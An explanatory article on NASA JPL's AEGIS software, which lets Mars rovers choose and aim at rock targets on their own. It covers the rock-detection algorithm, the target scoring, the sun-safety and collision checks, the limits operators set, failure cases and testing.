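# AEGIS: how NASA's Mars rovers choose their own science targets

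## What AEGIS is and why a rover needs it

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that lets a Mars rover pick a rock and measure it before anyone on Earth has seen the place. It finds rocks in an image from one of the rover's cameras, ranks them by criteria that scientists set in advance, and points an instrument at the highest-ranked one or few. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it, and three rovers have used it: Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance.

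### An ordinary sol

A rover on Mars normally gets its instructions once per sol, the Martian day of about 24 hours 40 minutes. The commands, called the uplink plan, arrive early in the sol, when Earth is in the sky at the landing site. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this schedule to the long travel time of radio signals and the rotation of Mars. A signal takes up to 24 minutes to travel between the planets, according to Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves*, so the signals for a question and its answer would take at most 48 minutes. Even so, the wait grows to most of a day because the radio link is open only at certain times, and because people have to study the images, agree on targets and write the commands before they can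 send the next plan.

*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes a typical plan. The rover first measures targets that scientists picked from images already on Earth, and then it drives. After the drive, it photographs its new surroundings, but those pictures reach Earth only shortly before planning for the next sol begins. Meanwhile, hours of usable light and rover power often go by at the new location, according to JPL's project page for AEGIS.

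The gap can be longer than an afternoon because plans sometimes cover several sols. If Opportunity drove on the first sol of a three-sol plan, it could do only untargeted work on the second and third, according to Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*.

After a drive, the rover can still do useful untargeted work, such as taking wide panoramas, photographing the sun or sky for atmospheric studies, or running samples through its onboard laboratory. None of this requires anyone to know what lies around the rover. Opportunity's navigation cameras had a 45-degree field of view, so an error of a few degrees in aim hardly mattered. At a distance of three metres, that view spans about two and a half metres, whereas Curiosity's laser samples a spot about half a millimetre across.

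### What the instruments need

That laser belongs to ChemCam, an instrument on Curiosity's mast that uses laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS). Its pulses turn a speck of rock into plasma, and the plasma's light shows which chemical elements the rock contains. ChemCam can do this from up to seven metres away. Francis, Estlin and colleagues give the spot size as 0.3 to 0.5 mm in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*. The laser usually fires at a small grid of points on one rock, called a raster, and a telescopic camera called the Remote Micro-Imager (RMI) takes pictures before and after. A photograph in The Planetary Society's *Curiosity sol 1951 post-drive AEGIS target* shows a rock that AEGIS chose, with nine bright points in a three-by-three grid near the centre of a patch where the blasts have cleared away the dust.

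The RMI images little more than the spot the laser hits. Its field of view is about one degree, or 6 cm of rock at three metres, so a person or software has to decide exactly where to point it. That takes a direction and a distance, which both come from the NavCam, the wide-angle stereo camera on the same mast. Perseverance's instrument can focus itself, but its search for focus needs a reasonable estimate of the distance to start from.

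The images also have to be taken after the last drive. A pointing command is relative to the rover's position, and driving changes the angle and range to every nearby rock. The team therefore can't use pictures from before a drive to aim the laser afterward, even if the target rock appears in them.

Perseverance carries ChemCam's successor, SuperCam, which adds a microphone that records the laser shots and other kinds of spectroscopy that give information about minerals as well as elements. Targeting is much the same as with ChemCam. Each laser point covers 1 to 2 mm, a whole raster covers a few centimetres, and the rock is typically 2 to 7 metres away.

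On Opportunity, which had no laser, AEGIS pointed Pancam, a high-resolution camera with a set of colour filters. A full Pancam frame covers 16 degrees, and taking it through many filters produces so much data that sending it home uses a lot of the radio link's capacity. With AEGIS, the rover could instead take a quarter-size frame, 4 degrees across, around a single rock and send it in high quality. Mini-TES, a thermal spectrometer with a field of view of about a degree or less, was also a candidate for use with AEGIS, but after more than six years on Mars it no longer worked.

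Curiosity also uses AEGIS to correct its aim at targets people have already chosen, in a second mode called pointing refinement. Some of the most interesting features in Gale Crater, where the rover works, are mineral veins less than 5 mm wide, and a small error in the mast's aim is enough to miss them. The main use of AEGIS, though, is choosing a target in the hours after a drive.

### What teams did before

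One option was for the rover to stay where it was until its images had reached Earth and a new plan had come back. *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015) explains that the measurements then take time out of the next day's plan, while the free time after the drive is wasted. The next day's plan may also have no room for the measurements. In September 2008 Opportunity left Victoria crater for Endeavour crater, 19 km away, and two years later it was about halfway there. On a journey like that, a team may well decide to drive on at once, and then the rover never examines the stopping place closely.

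The team could also measure as much as possible before the rover moved off. This is still the normal way to work. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* reports that scientists looking at images still select most of Curiosity's ChemCam targets. But Perseverance's mission plan calls for covering large distances, and Francis and colleagues report that driving often takes up most of the time in a plan, sometimes leaving less time for measurements beforehand. During one 2.44 km stretch they describe, which took 83 sols, AEGIS picked 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser.

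The remaining option was blind targeting. The team commanded Curiosity to fire ChemCam at a fixed angle from the rover after the drive, whatever lay there. This needed no image or decision. The team used it productively, but they could not choose what they measured. "Half the time it would just hit soil," said Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Francis added that soil measurements were useful too, but that rock interested the scientists more.

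Blind targeting at a fixed angle samples the ground without anyone's preferences shaping the choice, which can be useful in a survey. But the scientists mostly wanted rock, often a particular kind, and where stones are scattered over sand, a fixed angle usually hits sand.

### From OASIS to AEGIS

The idea of letting the rover choose goes back to OASIS (Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), a JPL research project of the early 2000s. The project began because rovers could drive farther with each mission, but the capacity of the radio link did not grow nearly as fast. Sojourner covered about 100 metres in its entire 1997 mission, while Opportunity once drove more than 220 metres in a single sol. Castano, Estlin and colleagues (2007) concluded in *OASIS* that the data reaching Earth per metre driven would keep shrinking, and that scientists might never examine much of the ground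 a rover crossed.

OASIS was much more ambitious than AEGIS. Its image analysis found rocks and estimated their brightness, texture, size and shape, while other routines looked for clouds and dust devils. A second stage judged which rocks mattered. It could look for rocks that matched scientists' descriptions, rocks unlike any it had already analyzed, or typical examples of each kind. When something scored high enough, the system sent a "science alert" to CASPER, an automated planner, which tried to fit a new measurement into the rover's schedule. CASPER had to stay within limits on time, power and memory, and could not drop anything that people on Earth had marked as mandatory. If it found no better plan within its time limit, it restored the old one. Depending on the alert, the rover might stop and wait to hear from Earth, take another image from where it stood, or drive closer for a better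 look.

The team tested this on FIDO, a research rover, in the Mars Yard, JPL's artificial Martian terrain. In ten runs, the rover had to spot a total of 40 white rocks as it drove past. Castano and colleagues report a detection rate of 85 percent, with no false alarms. They also write that the rover found 36 of the 40, which would be 90 percent, but their count of six misses fits the lower figure. The rocks were easy to spot because most rocks in the Mars Yard are dark, and the team had brought in the white ones for the test. The more important result was that the whole process worked on a moving vehicle, from taking the first image to changing the plan and taking the extra picture.

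AEGIS grew out of one part of OASIS. Castano and colleagues describe a rover that waits at the end of the day for someone to tell it which rocks to sample, and they suggest onboard analysis as an improvement on sampling blindly. They name ChemCam as a candidate for this, five years before Curiosity landed. *Onboard Autonomous Rover Science*, another paper on OASIS, describes a version for the end of a drive that is close to AEGIS in outline. The rover takes part of a panorama, searches it for a target and photographs that target with a narrow-angle camera.

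The planner, CASPER, was not sent to Mars "due to computing requirements", according to Estlin and colleagues. In the Mars Yard tests, it ran on a 2.5 GHz Pentium with a gigabyte of memory and took about six seconds to deal with an alert. Opportunity's processor ran at 20 MHz. A crude estimate based on clock speed alone turns those six seconds into more than twelve minutes. AEGIS also had to stay under 4 MB of memory to avoid disturbing the rover's other software, and the original target detection alone had used 64 MB.

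With OASIS, the rover could decide that a rock was worth rearranging the day for, but AEGIS leaves out the planner that made this possible. Instead, people on Earth set aside time, power and memory for a measurement in advance, and the software chooses where to point. If it finds nothing suitable, those resources go unused. Estlin and colleagues regarded this as a compromise and hoped to bring the planner back in a later version. Perseverance eventually got an onboard planner, which JPL (2025) calls Simple Planner, but it is separate from AEGIS.

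### Three rovers

JPL uploaded AEGIS to Opportunity in December 2009, and in March 2010 the rover completed the full sequence from navigation image to Pancam close-up for the first time, near Concepción crater. AEGIS won NASA's 2011 Software of the Year award for that work. Engineers installed a version for ChemCam on Curiosity in October 2015, and the science team has used it routinely since May 2016. AEGIS first chose targets for Perseverance's SuperCam on 18 May 2022, when it picked two rocks (JPL, *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time*, 2022).

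According to JPL, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance by 11 May 2026. That is about 60 a year on Curiosity and a little over 70 on Perseverance. Perseverance's total was 170 in late September 2024, so its pace has been fairly steady.

Francis and Estlin wrote that none of Curiosity's first 130 or so AEGIS targets would have been observed without onboard autonomy. That is very likely true of the individual rocks, since the rover measured them when nobody on Earth could have pointed the laser. But the rover could still have used the laser on some of those afternoons with blind targeting, so part of what AEGIS adds is better targets rather than extra ones.

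## How a run is set up and a target chosen

A run of AEGIS begins on Earth, while the team is planning a drive. For Opportunity, scientists filled out a request that specified at what point in the drive AEGIS should run, the area it should search and the kind of rock they wanted, according to *Software on Mars* in Communications of the ACM. Engineers turned this into a command with 33 parameters. Estlin and colleagues explain that a run on Curiosity takes four to eight commands, not counting those for the laser. For Perseverance, operators usually choose only the direction of the source image (the one AEGIS will search) and check a few key settings.

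The settings for what to reject and what to prefer are together called the target profile, or in some papers the target signature or scene profile. Tara Estlin, who led the AEGIS work, told Tech Briefs that engineers ask the scientists which rocks they want to find, then look for measurable properties that distinguish those rocks. For a survey of bedrock, the profile might favor light patches with smooth borders. Near a crater, scientists may want the rock that the impact threw out, which is usually darker. These rules depend on the local geology, so a profile for bright outcrop (rock still in place) works only where the outcrop is brighter than its surroundings.

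The team also has to aim the source image at a place nobody has seen, so they choose a direction likely to have rocks in view. They can limit the search to rectangles within the image, for example to exclude the rover's arm or wheel tracks. Perseverance can also search an image it has already stored, according to NASA JPL. Brand, a SuperCam engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that since an upgrade in February 2023, AEGIS can pick targets in front of Perseverance as well as on its right side.

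### How Rockster outlines a rock

Rockster (Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping) is the part of AEGIS that finds possible targets. It looks for sharp changes in brightness and joins them into closed outlines. *Using a Multicore Processor for Rover Autonomous Science* (Bornstein, Estlin and colleagues, 2011) describes the steps. Rockster first blurs the image slightly, averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a five-by-five square, so that fine grain doesn't produce edges. It then measures how fast the brightness changes across and down the image and keeps the pixels where the change is steepest. Only a strong edge can start a line, but weaker edge pixels can extend it.

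Many of these lines trace something other than the border of a rock, such as the horizon or texture within a rock or in the soil. A line may also have taken the wrong branch where two edges meet, and the border has gaps where rock and soil are about equally bright. Rockster therefore cuts the lines into short pieces without sharp bends, then adds new pieces to connect ends that lie close together.

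In the last main step, Rockster floods the image, which Bornstein and colleagues compare to pouring in water from the sides. The water can't cross an edge, so any area with a complete border stays dry. Rockster then cleans up stray specks and traces the dry areas, whose outlines become the candidate targets. An image has at most a few hundred of them, according to Mobility Engineering's *Memory-Efficient Onboard Rock Segmentation* (2013).

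This procedure does not test whether an outlined area is rock, so it can also outline a small crater or a patch of disturbed soil. Rockster also misses features without a clear border, such as many rock layers. It can often find outcrop, which tends to differ from the soil in brightness. Outcrop often lies flush with the ground, but that is mainly a problem for methods that use stereo images to find things that stick up. A little loose soil on top can break up an outcrop's outline, but the gap-filling step rejoins many of the pieces.

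In *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, Estlin, Gaines and colleagues describe a second detector, TextureCam, that they hoped to put on Curiosity if memory allowed. It learns from images in which people have labeled the types of surface, then classifies each pixel of a new image by the pattern of light and dark around it. Estlin hoped a method like this would pick out layering. In 2024, Francis and colleagues still named Rockster as the detector in use on Perseverance.

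Rockster can miss a rock or outline something that isn't one, and settings that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Estlin and colleagues usually run it in a mode that reports few false targets but finds fewer of the real rocks. This makes sense because AEGIS measures only the top target or the top few. If Rockster misses ten rocks out of thirty, the best of the remaining twenty is probably almost as good as the best of all thirty. But a false target that scores well uses up a measurement that could have gone to a rock. The opposite setting might be better for counting all the rocks in an image.

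### Measuring and filtering the targets

AEGIS next computes a set of numbers, or features, for each outline:

- **Size:** the number of pixels inside the outline, the radius of the largest circle that fits within it, and the lengths of the two axes of the best-fitting ellipse.
- **Brightness:** the average gray level of the pixels. The spread of gray levels serves as a rough measure of texture.
- **Shape:** how elongated the ellipse is, and a "ruggedness" score, which is the square of the perimeter divided by the area. A circle scores about 12.6 and a square 16, whatever their size, and a ragged outline scores higher.
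- **Position:** where the target lies in the image and, on the later rovers, its direction and distance from the rover.

These are only rough guides to geology. For example, a pale rock in shadow looks dark, and a long, smooth rock gets a high ruggedness score because it is long.

On Opportunity, AEGIS had no distance data when it compared targets, so it could measure size only in pixels. A 10 cm stone two meters away looks as wide as a 50 cm boulder ten meters away, so a profile for large rocks also favored near ones. On Curiosity and Perseverance, stereo images provide the distance to each target, so AEGIS can estimate the target's true size.

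Filters then remove targets whose features fall outside set limits. On Opportunity, scientists could filter out very small targets, for example, and an optional mask removed anything that overlapped the rover's deck. Curiosity's version allows several filters at once, typically including one that removes rocks beyond the laser's seven-metre range. On Perseverance, AEGIS also drops targets that are too small for a laser raster or whose distance is too uncertain. Safety checks remove others, such as those too close to the direction of the sun.

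If no targets are left, the rover skips the measurement. Otherwise, AEGIS ranks the remaining targets, and one will rank first even if they are all poor. So if Rockster outlines a patch of soil in a scene without rocks, only a filter can stop AEGIS from choosing it.

### The scoring rule

On Opportunity, AEGIS ranked the targets by a score based on one or two features:

f = α1·x1 + β·α2·x2

Here x1 and x2 are the values of the two features. Each α is +1 if scientists want a high value and −1 if they want a low one. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second feature counts compared with the first, and a β of 0 removes the second feature.

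As an invented example, suppose the scientists want large, dark rocks, and each feature runs from 0 to 1. They set α1 = +1 for size, α2 = −1 for brightness and β = 0.5.

| Rock | Size | Brightness | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.7 |

Rock B scores higher when β is 0.5, because A loses more for its brightness than it gains from its size. If only size counts, A scores higher. The two tie when β is one third, so a modest change in one setting can point the rover's camera at a different rock. The example also depends on measuring size and brightness on a common scale. If size were in pixels and brightness in gray levels, a β of 0.5 would no longer mean that brightness counts half as much as size.

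Opportunity's team used this profile for the first full run, near Concepción crater on sol 2172. Estlin and colleagues list the score as the radius of the largest inscribed circle minus 0.5 times the brightness. The ten highest-ranked targets all fitted the profile. On several other runs, the team ranked targets by size or brightness alone. They could use at most two features because the command had no room for more parameters. Earlier versions of AEGIS had accepted any number of features.

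Curiosity's version removed that limit. The score is still a weighted sum, but each feature has its own α and β, and scientists can include any number of features. They can also use several profiles in one run, and filter and rank the targets again as often as they want.

With a weighted sum, having more of a preferred property always raises a target's score. If scientists prefer large rocks, the largest gains the most, so they need a filter with an upper size limit to exclude enormous ones. Francis and Estlin describe the ranking on Curiosity a little differently, as a comparison with an "optimum set of parameters". Taken literally, this would mean that a rock could lose points for being too large, but it may just be a simpler description of the weighted sum for a general audience.

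### Pointing the instrument

After selecting a rock, AEGIS chooses a point on it to target. On Opportunity and Curiosity, this is the center of the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline. That point is as far as possible from the edge, which leaves the most room for aiming error. The centroid, which normally means the average position of all the rock's pixels, can fall outside a crescent-shaped rock, but Francis and colleagues give it as the reference point on Perseverance.

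On Opportunity, another onboard program, Visual Target Tracking, then took a stereo pair of images, worked out the distance to the chosen point and supplied what the rover needed to aim Pancam. On Curiosity, AEGIS also has to position the laser's raster, or grid of shots. It uses the grid's planned size to calculate where the first shot should go so that the grid is centered on the target.

Opportunity photographed one target per run. On Curiosity, operators decide how many to measure, and before the upload Estlin and colleagues expected to choose the top three to five. The limit on Perseverance has been five since the 2023 upgrade. For Curiosity's sol 1400, the team set AEGIS to find bright outcrop after a drive of about 13 metres. According to JPL, ChemCam had fired at all nine points on the chosen rock and taken its before-and-after pictures less than 30 minutes after the NavCam took the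 source image.

Much of the wait is for computation. Rockster often took 10 to 15 minutes on Opportunity's 20 MHz processor, which also ran the rest of the rover's software. To keep AEGIS within its 4 MB of memory, the programmers packed data tightly. For example, they stored some images with one bit per pixel, so a full frame of about a million pixels takes up 128 kilobytes.

Curiosity's processor runs at 133 MHz, and AEGIS has to use less than 16 MB of its memory. Francis and colleagues reported in 2016 that a run takes four to eight minutes, including the time to take the image and work out distances from the stereo pair. NASA JPL gives a range of 150 to 450 seconds, with the time rising almost in proportion to the number of targets found. On a 3 GHz desktop computer, AEGIS takes less than a second for a typical image. On Perseverance, AEGIS puts off part of the stereo computation, which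 saves about two minutes per run.

### Pointing refinement

AEGIS has a second mode, pointing refinement, because the mast's aim is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians (mrad), according to NASA JPL. The causes include slack in the motors, temperature changes, settling of the rover and the limits of stereo vision. At five metres, an error of 2 mrad moves the laser spot by 10 mm. If the team aims at the middle of a mineral vein 5 mm wide, an error of 2.5 mm across the vein is enough to miss it.

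A raster can still miss the vein, because its points are usually 1 to 2 mrad apart, which is 5 to 10 mm at five metres. Before AEGIS, the team often had to take a close-up with the RMI, ChemCam's telescopic camera, wait for the image to reach Earth, and then send a correction. They sometimes had to repeat this several times, so hitting one vein could take days.

With pointing refinement, the rover corrects its own aim. It takes an RMI image where the team has told it to point, and AEGIS searches that image for the kind of feature the team has specified, often a bright vein. AEGIS then centres the raster on the highest-ranked match. At five metres the RMI's view is 10 cm wide, so a vein that the laser would have missed by a centimetre is normally still in the image. This adds about a minute and a half to the observation.

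If several veins are in view when AEGIS corrects the aim, it picks the one that best fits the profile, which may not be the one the scientists had in mind. Estlin told Tech Briefs about plans for a later version in which the team would mark the vein in an image and send a summary of that image to the rover.

Curiosity can also combine the two modes. AEGIS chooses a rock in a NavCam image, the RMI takes a close-up of it, and AEGIS then uses the close-up to refine the aim.

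### When the settings or the scene are wrong

After each run on Opportunity, the team received the source image and the positions of up to ten targets. The rover left out the targets' outlines to save data, but the positions were enough to show when something had gone wrong.

On sol 2204, all ten targets were in the rover's wheel tracks. The team had asked for large targets and expected no tracks in the image, but the drive had ended early, during a turn, leaving the rover in an unexpected place. The image contained no rocks, and the wheels had pressed the soil into shapes with clear edges. Estlin and colleagues already knew that AEGIS could select tracks, and they note that soil disturbed by the wheels has sometimes led to discoveries. They count these as false targets because nobody had meant to look at tracks, but they report no specific correction. The team could have excluded part of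 the image only if it had known where the tracks would be.

On sol 2325, the profile favored dark targets, and the top choice was a piece of cabling on the rover's deck. AEGIS had a mask for the deck, but the cables stuck out slightly beyond the mask's edge. Again there were no significant rocks in view, and Rockster found only two targets, neither of them a rock.

The run on sol 2428, also for dark targets, failed because the minimum size was too low. AEGIS could consider targets of fewer than 25 pixels, the area of a five-by-five square, in an image of about a million pixels. It found eight targets and chose a speck near the horizon. Seven of the eight, including the speck, were false, but the other was a real rock that AEGIS could have chosen instead. Estlin and colleagues say that the team changed AEGIS's parameters after the failures on sols 2325 and 2428 to prevent more like them. They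 do not list the changes, but the obvious ones would be a larger deck mask and a higher minimum size.

In all three cases, the image was mainly soil, so the right result was to choose nothing, as AEGIS did on sols 2332 and 2407. On sol 2292, however, AEGIS found no targets because it reached its time limit first.

Perseverance has a milder version of the same problem. Its default profile favors light-toned outcrop, because outcrop there is usually paler than the loose soil around it. Where there is little outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock instead. But where the loose rocks are also few, small, dark or in shadow, it sometimes chooses a patch of pale soil between them. This happens when Rockster draws an outline that includes the soil, and the patch then ranks highly because it is bright. Francis and colleagues say that this happens in a small minority of runs, and apparently more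 often where the soil looks rough, perhaps because rough soil has more edges for Rockster to join.

They report no correction for this. The team can change the profile for every plan, but has found that one good profile works for long periods over varied ground. Soil measurements are not wasted either, since the SuperCam team sometimes chooses soil deliberately.

In another case, Perseverance chose its own path to the end of a drive and stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and tilted upward, so the sun was in the source image. Rockster found very few targets in the glare, and AEGIS rejected all of them because it could not estimate their distances reliably, so SuperCam measured nothing. For the rest of that series of drives, the team aimed the source image so that it would usually face away from the west, even when the rover chose its own route.

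## How operators limit what AEGIS may do

The rover has usually measured the rock AEGIS chose before anyone on Earth learns which one it was. Nobody can step in during a run, so the limits must be in place beforehand. People settle most of the details when they write the uplink plan, and software on the rover rejects targets and commands that could cause damage. The team also tested AEGIS for months on each rover before relying on it.

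### What people decide in advance

AEGIS runs only when a command in the uplink plan starts it. Opportunity loaded it into working memory before each use, which took less than 30 seconds, and lost it when the computer next shut down, which happened several times a sol. Francis and colleagues report that Perseverance's team includes AEGIS in most plans with a drive, unless energy is very short or something else needs the time afterward. During the 83 sols in which SuperCam measured 112 targets, the team used AEGIS in 45 of the 48 plans it wrote. Curiosity's team uses it on almost every drive when there is enough power, according to NASA JPL (2017).

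The plan also determines where AEGIS looks by setting the direction of the source image and any rectangles that limit the search. Opportunity's deck needed its own mask because solar panels and antennas are full of closed shapes with sharp edges, which Rockster readily outlines. AEGIS used the camera's viewing angle to calculate where the panels and the main antenna would appear in the image, then placed the mask there.

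Operators could give each run on Opportunity a deadline, either as a maximum duration or as a clock time. AEGIS checked the rover's clock as it worked and stopped searching when the deadline approached. The team could therefore schedule a run just before a radio session or a planned shutdown without worrying that a slow search would delay it. Rockster also tracked its use of memory and computing time, and stopped if either went over a limit. An unfinished run produces nothing, as happened on sol 2292, because Rockster has no complete outlines until its last steps.

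The team reserves power, time and memory for the follow-up measurement. Estlin and colleagues explain that this lets people verify, before sending the plan, that the rover will have enough of each and will be in the right state. The reservation is wasted if the measurement isn't made. Five of Opportunity's first 16 runs ended without a Pancam picture. In three of them, AEGIS found no targets. In the other two, on sols 2247 and 2278, it found outcrop but could not move the mast because of an error during the drive. An onboard planner could have avoided some of this waste, but it would also have changed the plan after people had checked it.

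People also decide what the instrument will do after it points at a target. Opportunity's team wrote a separate set of commands for Pancam each time. When the radio link had little room for data, they could use fewer color filters and compress the pictures more. Curiosity's team decides the layout of the laser raster. On Perseverance, engineers prepare the laser commands with the same tools they use for targets that people choose. SuperCam typically fires 300 times per target.

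These limits leave AEGIS to decide which things in the image count as targets, which of them best fits the scientists' criteria, and exactly where on that target to point. On Opportunity, AEGIS finished once it had picked a position in the image, and commands written on Earth controlled the remaining steps. AEGIS can also end a run without choosing a target. But it can't drive closer to a rock, reach out with the arm, or add laser shots if the first ones reveal something unusual.

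### Keeping the sun out of the telescope

Even this narrow choice can cause damage, because it determines where a powerful laser fires and where a sensitive telescope looks. SuperCam's laser leaves small pits in the titanium plate used to calibrate it, so it could also damage other parts of the rover. The telescope that focuses the laser would also focus sunlight. ChemCam has no sun cover, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam Sun Safety* (2017), and the other cameras on its mast sometimes have to look at the sun.

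The harm the sun can do depends on the telescope's focus, according to *Operations approach for keeping the Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam instrument safe* (Peret, Gasnault and colleagues, 2023). When ChemCam is focused about two metres away, sunlight mainly heats a baffle around one of its mirrors, and the instrument can follow the sun for up to three minutes. The rover uses this setting whenever the mast moves to point another camera. At other focus settings, which ChemCam needs for most rocks, the sun can damage its optical fiber or light sensors within seconds.

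At those settings, the rover's flight software keeps the sun out of a cone around the direction in which ChemCam is pointing. The cone extends 13 degrees from its center line, and Peret and colleagues give its parts:

| Part of the cone | Degrees |
|---|---|
| ChemCam's sensitivity to the sun | 5 |
| Angular margin | 3 |
| Largest error in the rover's estimate of its own orientation | 5 |
| Total | 13 |

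Suppose the rover calculates that the sun is exactly 13 degrees from ChemCam's line of sight. If the rover has misjudged its orientation by the full 5 degrees in the worst direction, the sun is only 8 degrees away. If another error takes up the 3 degrees of margin, the sun is 5 degrees away, at the edge of the zone where it could do harm. The rule is conservative because adding the parts together assumes that the worst errors all happen at once and in the same direction.

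The flight software keeps ChemCam another 4 degrees away from the sun in case the mast breaks down while the instrument is pointing at the sky. The sun's daily path shifts slightly from one sol to the next, so the extra 4 degrees give the team at least 16 sols to fix the problem before the sun comes into view. ChemCam also can't point anywhere the sun will be in the next 24 hours.

Francis and Estlin call the risk from the sun surprising but real, even though the targets are rocks on the ground. On Curiosity, pointing ChemCam at least 17 degrees below level is safe at any time of day. Thirteen of those degrees are for the cone, and the other 4 are there because the horizon would appear that far below level from the top of Mount Sharp, the mountain Curiosity is climbing. From a mast about two metres high, a line of sight 17 degrees below level reaches flat ground about six and a half metres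 away. ChemCam's range is seven metres, so on flat ground only the most distant targets lie above that line. If the ground rises in front of the rover, much closer rocks can too. ChemCam can still point at them, as long as they are outside the zone around the sun's path over the whole sol.

Perseverance's limits are looser. Its designers changed SuperCam so that it can follow the sun for a full sol at its safe focus setting. They also cut the margins by about 7 degrees in total, partly because the rover's orientation is better known and partly because Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed, is flatter than Gale.

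### Why there are two layers of checks

Before AEGIS was installed, Curiosity's flight software could stop ChemCam from pointing at the rover. It also rejects any movement of the mast or the focus that would break the sun-safety rules. When people choose a target, they check these rules on Earth so that the rover doesn't waste time on a command it will reject. People can't do this for a rock that AEGIS has just found, so AEGIS has to check the rules itself.

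According to Estlin and colleagues, AEGIS on Curiosity uses a model of the rover's body and its moving parts to rule out any target on the rover, whatever position those parts are in. Because the laser also fires at points around the target's center, AEGIS enlarges each target by the size of the planned raster before comparing it with the model.

To protect ChemCam from the sun, the team makes sure that the whole source image covers a safe area. A raster on a rock near the edge of the image could still point ChemCam outside that area, so AEGIS drops targets close to the edge. The team can also set a range of directions and heights, and AEGIS excludes everything outside it. JPL calls these permitted areas "keep-in zones" and says AEGIS also uses the sun's current position.

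The flight software blocks any unsafe command from AEGIS, which protects the hardware even if AEGIS has a bug. But the rover then loses all or part of the measurement. AEGIS's own checks save observations by dropping unsafe targets earlier, while it can still choose the next rock on its list.

Perseverance's flight software prevents SuperCam from pointing too close to the sun unless the instrument is at its safe focus setting, and prevents the focus from changing while it is pointing there. The software also blocks the laser from firing if the beam would hit the rover or a safety zone around it. These rules apply to every command, whether AEGIS or people chose the target.

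Francis and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no AEGIS action on Perseverance had triggered the flight software's protections. JPL's project page, with figures up to 11 May 2026, still reports none after 293 targets. This is good evidence that AEGIS's own checks are strict enough. But if each target counts as a separate trial, zero in 293 would not be surprising even if the true rate were one in several hundred. The record also doesn't show how many good rocks AEGIS has excluded unnecessarily, for example because they were near the edge of an image.

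The two layers are not completely independent either, because both rely on information about the rover's orientation and the position of its parts. An error in that information could cause errors in both. The 5 degrees in ChemCam's cone allow for some of this, and Curiosity's flight software restricts mast movements unless it has a good estimate of the rover's orientation. People can also switch off part of the outer layer. If a hill blocks the sun, Curiosity's team can mark the hill as safe to look at, which suspends the sun check for that area. Peret and colleagues warn that this needs care, since the software cannot check that the hill is really there.

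### Storing a target for later

On Perseverance, AEGIS can choose a target and leave the measurement for later. It stores the target's position as a coordinate frame, a reference point for aiming SuperCam. According to JPL's page, these frames remain in memory while the rover sleeps. The team can therefore run AEGIS soon after a drive and schedule SuperCam for a time that suits the rest of the plan.

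When AEGIS stores a target, it checks for collisions using the positions of the arm and suspension at the time it chose the target. If the rover then drives, the target will be in a different direction, and the laser's path might cross part of the rover or SuperCam might point too close to the sun. If the arm moves, it could end up between SuperCam and the rock. AEGIS therefore checks for movement just before the measurement and cancels the target if the arm, wheels or other mechanisms have moved.

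This simple, cautious rule cancels a target even if the arm has moved somewhere harmless, because AEGIS does not repeat the full safety check. The rover then loses the measurement, so planners have to make sure that nothing they schedule between the two steps will move the arm or wheels. Francis and colleagues describe the extra work of using AEGIS as minimal, but people have to check this rule, among others, each time.

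### Testing on Opportunity

The AEGIS team didn't have the money or time to build a new version of Opportunity's flight software, so they made AEGIS a separate module and ran it through an existing command for dust-devil detection software. This left less new code that could interfere with the rest of the rover, but they still had to show that the module would do no harm.

The programmers began with small automated tests of individual functions and had 348 by the end. Whenever they found a bug, they first wrote a test that failed because of it, then fixed it and kept the test in case the bug came back. They also ran AEGIS every night on 246 navigation camera images from Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, which showed dunes, craters, outcrop and loose stones.

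The team used the 246 images to tune AEGIS, then recorded its results as the correct answers for later runs. The team could therefore use the nightly tests to check whether a code change had altered AEGIS's behavior, but not to measure how well it would do on new terrain. They tried to reduce this problem by including many kinds of terrain, which mattered because some settings could not be changed after the upload.

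Three groups reviewed all the code: the AEGIS developers, the people who wrote Opportunity's flight software, and other JPL programmers who didn't know either system well. The team then stopped changing the code and tested it on simulators of the rover's electronics. Finally, they ran it on a full set of rover hardware in a large indoor sandbox. They gave it bad settings and too little memory, and interrupted it in several ways. To pass, AEGIS had to either work correctly or fail without harming the rover. A poor choice of target could still pass, as in the later pictures of wheel tracks and a cable.

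A review board examined the plans and results before approving the upload in December 2009. Over the next few months, the team tested different parts of AEGIS on Mars, ending with the first full run in March 2010.

### Gradual release on Curiosity and Perseverance

On Curiosity, AEGIS would control a laser and add about 21,000 lines of code to flight software that already had 3.8 million. The team tested it on Curiosity's twin at JPL and confirmed that the laser and sun checks worked and that AEGIS could run alongside the rover's usual background tasks. A fault that developed in ChemCam's autofocus in November 2014 delayed the upload. Engineers worked around the fault by changing the instrument's software, then checked AEGIS and found that it needed no changes.

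After installing AEGIS in October 2015, the team gave it more authority step by step. At first it only processed images and selected targets under various conditions. The team later let it act on its selections, and finally let it point ChemCam and fire a normal series of laser pulses. On sol 1187, about five months before the general release, ChemCam collected data on two targets that AEGIS had picked in a NavCam image.

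The team finished these trials by February 2016. They then trained the scientists and operators, and released AEGIS for routine use in May, seven months after installation. The process took that long partly out of caution and partly because the trials had to fit around Curiosity's other work, including a carefully planned campaign at the Bagnold Dunes.

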